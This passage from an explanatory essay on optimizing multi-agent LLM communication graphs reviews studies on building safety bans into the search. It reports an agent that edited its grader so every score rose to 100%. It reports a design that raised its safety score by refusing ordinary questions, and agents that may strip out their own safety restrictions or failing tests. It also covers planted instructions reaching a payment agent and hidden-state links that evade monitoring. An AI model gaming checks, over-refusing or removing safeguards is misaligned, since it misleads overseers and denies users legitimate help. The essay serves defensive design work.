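where q is an ordinary question and y is its correct answer. The training data contained no harmful requests.

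The researchers tested three small teams: a pair of agents, a chain of three, and a "mixture" in which two experts report to a summarizer. They measured harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged it over four benchmarks of harmful requests. MATH500 tests mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Team | Link | Harmful compliance | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens |
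|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | text | 4.4 | 51.5% | 33.7% | 729 |
| Pair | latent | 31.1 | 65.3% | 35.7% | 511 |
| Chain | text | 3.2 | 58.3% | 26.6% | 1,042 |
| Chain | latent | 31.7 | 59.5% | 30.2% | 501 |
| Mixture | text | 12.5 | 80.6% | 34.7% | 1,123 |
| Mixture | latent | 20.8 | 76.8% | 43.2% | 532 |

Latent links used 30 to 53% fewer tokens and improved five of the six task scores. They also made all three teams more likely to carry out harmful requests, although the mixture did better on one of the four safety benchmarks.

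The increase seems to come partly from how responses begin. In the team of two, the probability that the receiver started with a refusal was 0.84 with text and 0.29 with the latent link. Forcing the response to begin with "Sorry" reduced harmful compliance from 31.1 to 1.6.

Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary questions rewards answering but doesn't reward the link for preserving refusals. If so, the training may weaken refusals more than the use of hidden states does. The text links had no comparable training, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

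Pressure to save tokens would probably favor latent links wherever a designer can use them. A simple search objective is U(G) − λC(G), where U is the average of the two task benchmarks and C is the number of tokens. In all three teams, the latent version has a higher U and a lower C, so it scores higher for any λ ≥ 0. This objective leaves out the rise in harmful compliance and the training that latent links require. The prediction that token pressure would favor latent links is also an inference, because no optimizer in the study chose between them and text.

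For now, the pressure applies mainly to teams built from open models, because the links need access to the models' internal numbers. The study used models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

A latent link doesn't reopen a connection that the engineer has removed, but it makes a permitted connection harder to supervise. If the summarizer sends hidden states to the payment agent, the engineer can't read them to see whether a planted instruction got through. A filter like RECONS, which looks for private details in messages, would have no text to search. Huzaifa and colleagues didn't measure whether latent links leak more of these details than text does.

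## Can the safety restriction be built into the search?

An engineer who wants to forbid a link can build that rule into the search in four main ways. A permitted-edge mask limits which links the optimizer can use. A reachability check rejects any graph that leaves a route between two agents that must stay apart. A safety penalty lowers the score of a dangerous graph. Multi-objective search scores safety separately from performance and keeps the graphs with the best combinations of the two.

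### Four formulas

Let X be the matrix of zeros and ones that the optimizer proposes, and let M be the engineer's mask, with a 1 for each permitted link. The team runs with the graph

A = M ⊙ X,

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, as in AgentPrune. A forbidden link has a 0 in M, so it is absent from A whatever the optimizer proposes.

A mask leaves indirect routes open. To close them between a sender s and a receiver t, a program computes

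R = A + A² + … + Aⁿ⁻¹

and rejects the graph if the entry Rₛₜ is above 0. For this check, A has to include the links between rounds as well as those within a round.

The check takes little compute because no agent has to run, but it is strict. Of the purchasing team's 1,024 possible graphs, only 183 leave the researcher without a route to the payment agent. A more practical rule lets web text reach the payment agent only through an agent with a proper filter. If the reviewer has that filter, the program deletes the reviewer's row and column from A and looks for a remaining route. This version accepts 272 graphs, including 89 in which the researcher's findings can reach the payment agent through the reviewer.

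A safety penalty changes the objective to

U(G) − λC(G) − μH(G),

where H is a measure of harm and μ sets how much it counts. H can be the number of forbidden links in the graph, or something that testers measure, such as the share of planted instructions that the payment agent obeys.

Multi-objective search doesn't need a value for μ. If S is a safety score, graph G dominates graph G′ when

U(G) ≥ U(G′) and S(G) ≥ S(G′),

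and G is strictly better on at least one of the two. The search keeps every graph that no other graph dominates. This set is called the Pareto front, and a person or a fixed rule then picks one graph from it.

### A forbidden link worth two points

Suppose the purchasing team completes 85% of orders without the link from the researcher to the payment agent and 87% with it. The optimizer doesn't penalize token use, but it subtracts μ points for each forbidden link.

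| Penalty μ | Score with the link | Score without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 85 | link returns |
| 2 | 85 | 85 | tie |
| 3 | 84 | 85 | link stays closed |

The link returns whenever μ is below 2. This is the retention rule with one more term subtracted. A penalty of 3 points keeps the link out for now, but if a new model or a new kind of order raised the link's benefit to 5 points, the score with the link would be 90 − 3 = 87, and the link would return. A mask or a reachability check keeps the link closed regardless of how many points it would add.

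Noise makes the penalty even less reliable. With the standard error of 2.5 points estimated earlier for 800 runs, the link's measured benefit would exceed 3 points about one time in three. The engineer would need a penalty of about 8 points to reduce the chance of the measured benefit exceeding it to one in a hundred. The optimizer also has to run the team with the forbidden link before it can learn to avoid that link.

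Suppose testers plant instructions in suppliers' pages, and the payment agent obeys 4% of them without the link and 14% with it. If H is this percentage, the search restores the link when μ is below 0.2, because the penalty for 10 more points of harm is then smaller than the 2-point gain in accuracy. Multi-objective search would keep both graphs, because one is safer and the other is more accurate. A manager could then choose the graph without the link to keep H at or below 5%, or the graph with it to complete more orders.

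Both methods depend on the tests. If the testers try only attacks that fail on both graphs, the measured harm is zero for both. The penalty then has no effect, and multi-objective search discards the safer graph because the graph with the link dominates it. A penalty for each forbidden link avoids this problem because it counts links instead of successful attacks.

### Resilience as a second goal

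The studies below show what happens when a search optimizes for more than task performance, but none of them tested whether a forbidden link returns.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, come closest to the subject because their program outputs the communication graph itself. They wanted teams that keep working when agents fail at random. In each round, every agent gives a random answer with probability p. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that failure rate, its resilience is

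(1/F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

which equals 1 for a team whose accuracy never drops.

Measuring this for one graph can take hours. Zhou and colleagues therefore collected 7,936 test results and trained a small neural network to predict whether a team with a given graph would solve a problem at each failure rate. It was right 86% of the time on results held back from training. They then used GRPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters to write graphs. For a budget of m links, a graph with E links receives one of these rewards:

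- −1 if the format or the number of agents is wrong
- −(E − m)/m if the graph exceeds the budget
- predicted resilience + E/m if it stays within the budget

Every valid graph within the budget scores higher than any graph over it, so the budget works almost like a hard limit during training. But the trained model can still produce an invalid graph, and only a check on its output can guarantee the limit. A model trained to avoid forbidden links would need the same kind of check to guarantee that it avoids them.

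The last reward also favors using the whole budget. With m = 20, each additional link adds 0.05 to the reward, the same as a gain of 0.05 in predicted resilience. Zhou and colleagues found that teams with more links were generally more resilient, which they attribute to redundancy. A search for resilience therefore tends to add links, which conflicts with a safety restriction that removes them.

After the graph is set, a second stage rewrites each agent's prompt to suit its neighbors. The full method had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of benchmark, team size and link budget. On chess problems with ten agents and 20 links, it scored 0.822, against 0.731 for the best competitor. Leaving out either stage lowered resilience, so the graph accounts for part of the gain.

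Resilience, as measured here, is weak evidence of security. A team that answers correctly 30% of the time at every failure rate counts as perfectly resilient, and a random answer is much easier to withstand than a planted instruction. Like accuracy, resilience also doesn't measure whether secrets leak.

### Evolving capability and safety together

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) makes safety one of the search's two goals. The search evolves multi-agent systems written in Python, so a change to the code can alter prompts, links or both. It starts from seven hand-made designs, and in each of 20 generations Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new ones by modifying or combining earlier designs. The program groups similar designs and chooses parents from each group's Pareto front, so that one successful type doesn't replace all the others.

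The researchers ran a separate search for each of three benchmarks. The starting designs safely handled between 18.0% and 40.8% of harmful prompts.

| Benchmark | Most capable design: task score | Its safety | Safest design: task score | Its safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 79.0 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 85.2 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.2 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 95.2 |

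The safest design scored 1.2 points lower than the most capable one on MMLU, but 17 points lower on DROP, so it is better to see the trade-offs before choosing how heavily to weight safety. With a penalty of 0.2 task points for each point of safety lost, the safest of these designs would rank first on MMLU and GPQA, and the most capable one would rank first on DROP.

Rosser and Foerster report that safety rose by 79.4% on average while capability stayed the same or improved. The DROP result doesn't fit this description, because the design with the largest safety gain scored 62.0 on the task, while the safest starting design scored 71.4.

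They also ran the search on task performance alone, and safety rose modestly. In the AFlow experiment, by contrast, refusals became much rarer. A search that ignores safety can therefore raise or lower it.

### Weights, thresholds and trade-offs

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of search rules. Its search can rewrite the entire harness, which is everything around the language model, including prompts, tools, checks and the code that controls what runs when. The resulting harness also plans a new workflow graph for each task, so links change too, but no rule forbids any of them.

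The tasks came from SecRepoBench, where an agent fills a gap in the code of a real C or C++ project. Functionality is the share of solutions that pass the project's tests, and security is the share that block a known exploit. The search maintains several harnesses, each with its own pair of weights w₁ and w₂, and for each pair it minimizes

max(w₁(z₁ − f₁), w₂(z₂ − f₂)).

Here f₁ and f₂ are the harness's two scores, and z₁ and z₂ are the best values that any harness has reached so far. Only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls from these best values counts. If that is the security shortfall, better functionality can't make up for it, as it could in a weighted sum.

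The table compares this rule with several alternatives on the 30 tasks used for the search.

| Treatment of security | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Search for functionality only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Hard threshold | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Two separate searches, combined afterwards | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
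| Multi-objective search | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The threshold did poorly because the search stops selecting for higher security scores once a harness meets the minimum. This result isn't evidence against banning a link, because a link is either present or absent and there is no score to keep improving.

Multi-objective search beat the weighted sum by six tasks on security but only two on the combined measure. Yu and colleagues don't credit the search rule alone. Without two other components of their method, multi-objective search reached only 63.3% on the combined measure. The results on new tasks are stronger evidence for the whole method. The share of solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 50.0% to 86.7% on tasks with familiar types of crash, and from 36.7% to 66.7% on tasks with unfamiliar types.

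A separate run without those two components improved functionality by 13.3 points and security by 20.0 points on the 30 search tasks, or four and six more tasks respectively. However, the functionality baseline is inconsistent. The results for this run list the original harness at 56.7%, but the main results list it at 66.7% on the same tasks. Measured from 66.7%, the functionality gain is one task.

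A weighted sum can work well alongside a hard rule. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) searched over harnesses, the Python code that builds prompts, calls models and reads their answers. Its reward adds accuracy and safety with equal weight and subtracts one point for every 1,000 tokens. The safety score gives equal credit for refusing unsafe requests and for helping with harmless ones, so a harness can't succeed by refusing everything. The safety score reached 78.1%, compared with 56.9% for an earlier method that searched for accuracy alone.

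Under this reward, a change that adds three points of accuracy and loses two points of safety still counts as an improvement. But before any code runs, a separate program rejects code that imports banned modules, such as those for network access, or calls banned functions, however accurate it might be. An engineer could enforce a ban on a link between agents the same way if the program can trace what each agent reads.

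*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only a short set of instructions for a single agent, not code or links. The instructions cover how the agent should plan, use tools, check its work and stop. The agent runs each task seven times under different instructions, and the program scores each run on task performance, the quality of the steps and a safety risk, which reflects whether untrusted text from tools influenced the agent. The program discards runs only after the search, removing any that did worse than the first on the task or on safety, and then picks one of the rest.

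The table shows what different choices from the same runs would have given for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on travel planning.

| Choice | Task score | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.631 | 0.275 |
| Highest task score | 0.750 | 0.263 |
| Lowest risk | 0.538 | 0.022 |
| Default rule | 0.726 | 0.179 |

A designer can move between these choices without a new search. The scores are probably too favorable, because the program picks a run by the same measurements that the table reports, and some runs score well by luck. In a separate test with Qwen3 and 64 attacks, six succeeded against the original agent, and five succeeded when the program picked the best of seven runs with the original instructions. None succeeded against the full method, but that is only five fewer than with the best of seven runs.

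### Adding the rule after the search

Yu and colleagues argue that security has to be part of the search and can't be "bolted on afterwards". Their evidence is that an attempt to combine two separately evolved harnesses scored 53.3% on the combined measure, while a search for functionality alone scored 56.7%. That is a difference of one task, and the test covers only one way of adding security late. Still, the argument is plausible for secure programming, which depends on many decisions throughout the code.

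Mukherjee and Tanjim found a similar pattern for token use. A search that optimized all three goals at once scored 0.611 overall, while one that optimized accuracy first and tokens second scored 0.584. They explain that the first phase had fixed the harness's structure before the second began.

A forbidden link is a simpler case. An engineer can delete it from a finished graph, and the ban takes effect immediately. But deleting it this late can hurt performance, because the optimizer may already have cut a link that the ban makes valuable, such as the summarizer's link to the payment agent. If the forbidden link had been masked from the start of the search, the optimizer could have learned to keep the useful one.

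### When the safety score becomes the target

A penalty or a Pareto front covers only the harms that somebody tests, and a search can find designs that pass the tests without being safer. AgentBreeder's safest GPQA design scored 95.2 on safety partly because it refused questions outside its domain. Rosser and Foerster discovered this only because they also measured helpfulness with TruthfulQA, on which the design scored 49.6 while every starting design scored above 85.

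Even when the grader runs real exploits, a high security score doesn't guarantee secure code. In one variant of Harmony Harness, the program that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness that didn't lower functionality. This variant scored 100% on functionality and security, but Yu and colleagues inspected the code and found that it wasn't secure. In another test, they removed the protection around the grading files. The agent edited the grader, and every score rose to 100%.

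Overfitting can also be less obvious. A competing method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised security by 20.0 points on the search tasks but did not raise it on unfamiliar types of crash. Some of its harnesses were built on the assumption that bugs would be of the kinds common in the search tasks. The full version of Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and kept 20.0 of them on the unfamiliar types of crash.

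Designers can reduce the problem by keeping some safety tests out of the search, measuring helpfulness as well, and storing the grader where the search can't change it. But these measures don't cover harms that nobody thought to test for. A mask has an advantage because a closed link can't carry any attack, whether or not anyone tested for it.

### What a ban costs

A hard ban loses whatever the link contributes, which in the example is 20 of every 1,000 orders. The engineer can estimate this loss by training the team in a sandbox with and without the link. If the loss is too high, a filtered route through the reviewer might recover some of it.

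A more serious objection is that someone has to know in advance which links are dangerous. A list of named links is also useless for a generator that creates new agents for each task. The engineer can instead base the ban on what agents can do:

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if agent i reads untrusted text and agent j can move money.

This rule covers a second web researcher that the generator adds later. It doesn't cover a secret arrangement between the summarizer and the payment agent, because the summarizer has no access to the web. Multi-objective search could help find such cases. If the safest graphs on the Pareto front consistently lack the same link, the engineer has a reason to investigate that link.

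Banning a link may also make agents less likely to refuse harmful requests, as the experiments by Hagag and colleagues suggest, so an engineer should repeat the refusal tests afterward.

### Links that must stay

A mask says which links the optimizer may use but doesn't require it to keep any. The reviewer's warnings about fraud need that protection, since fraud is too rare in training to show up in the score. The engineer can add a second matrix L, with a 1 for each protected link, and run the team with

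A = L + (M − L) ⊙ X.

Every protected link must also be permitted, so L can have a 1 only where M does. The optimizer controls only the links that are permitted but not protected. A pruning program with a quota would leave the protected links out of its ranking.

Even a protected link can fail if the optimizer can change the agents at either end. AgentDropout could remove the reviewer from a round, and a search that edits prompts could tell the payment agent to ignore warnings. The engineer therefore has to protect the reviewer from removal and both agents' instructions from edits. An ordinary program that blocks the payment whenever the reviewer objects would be safer still.

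Harmony Harness similarly requires a new harness to keep every named self-test of the harness it came from, because the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its own harness may remove the safety restrictions written into it, and recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness. For a communication graph, M, L and the program that applies them should therefore be in files the optimizer can't edit.

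Protecting a link from pruning has its own risk. If a planted instruction misleads the reviewer, the optimizer can't cut the reviewer's link to the payment agent, even when orders start to fail.
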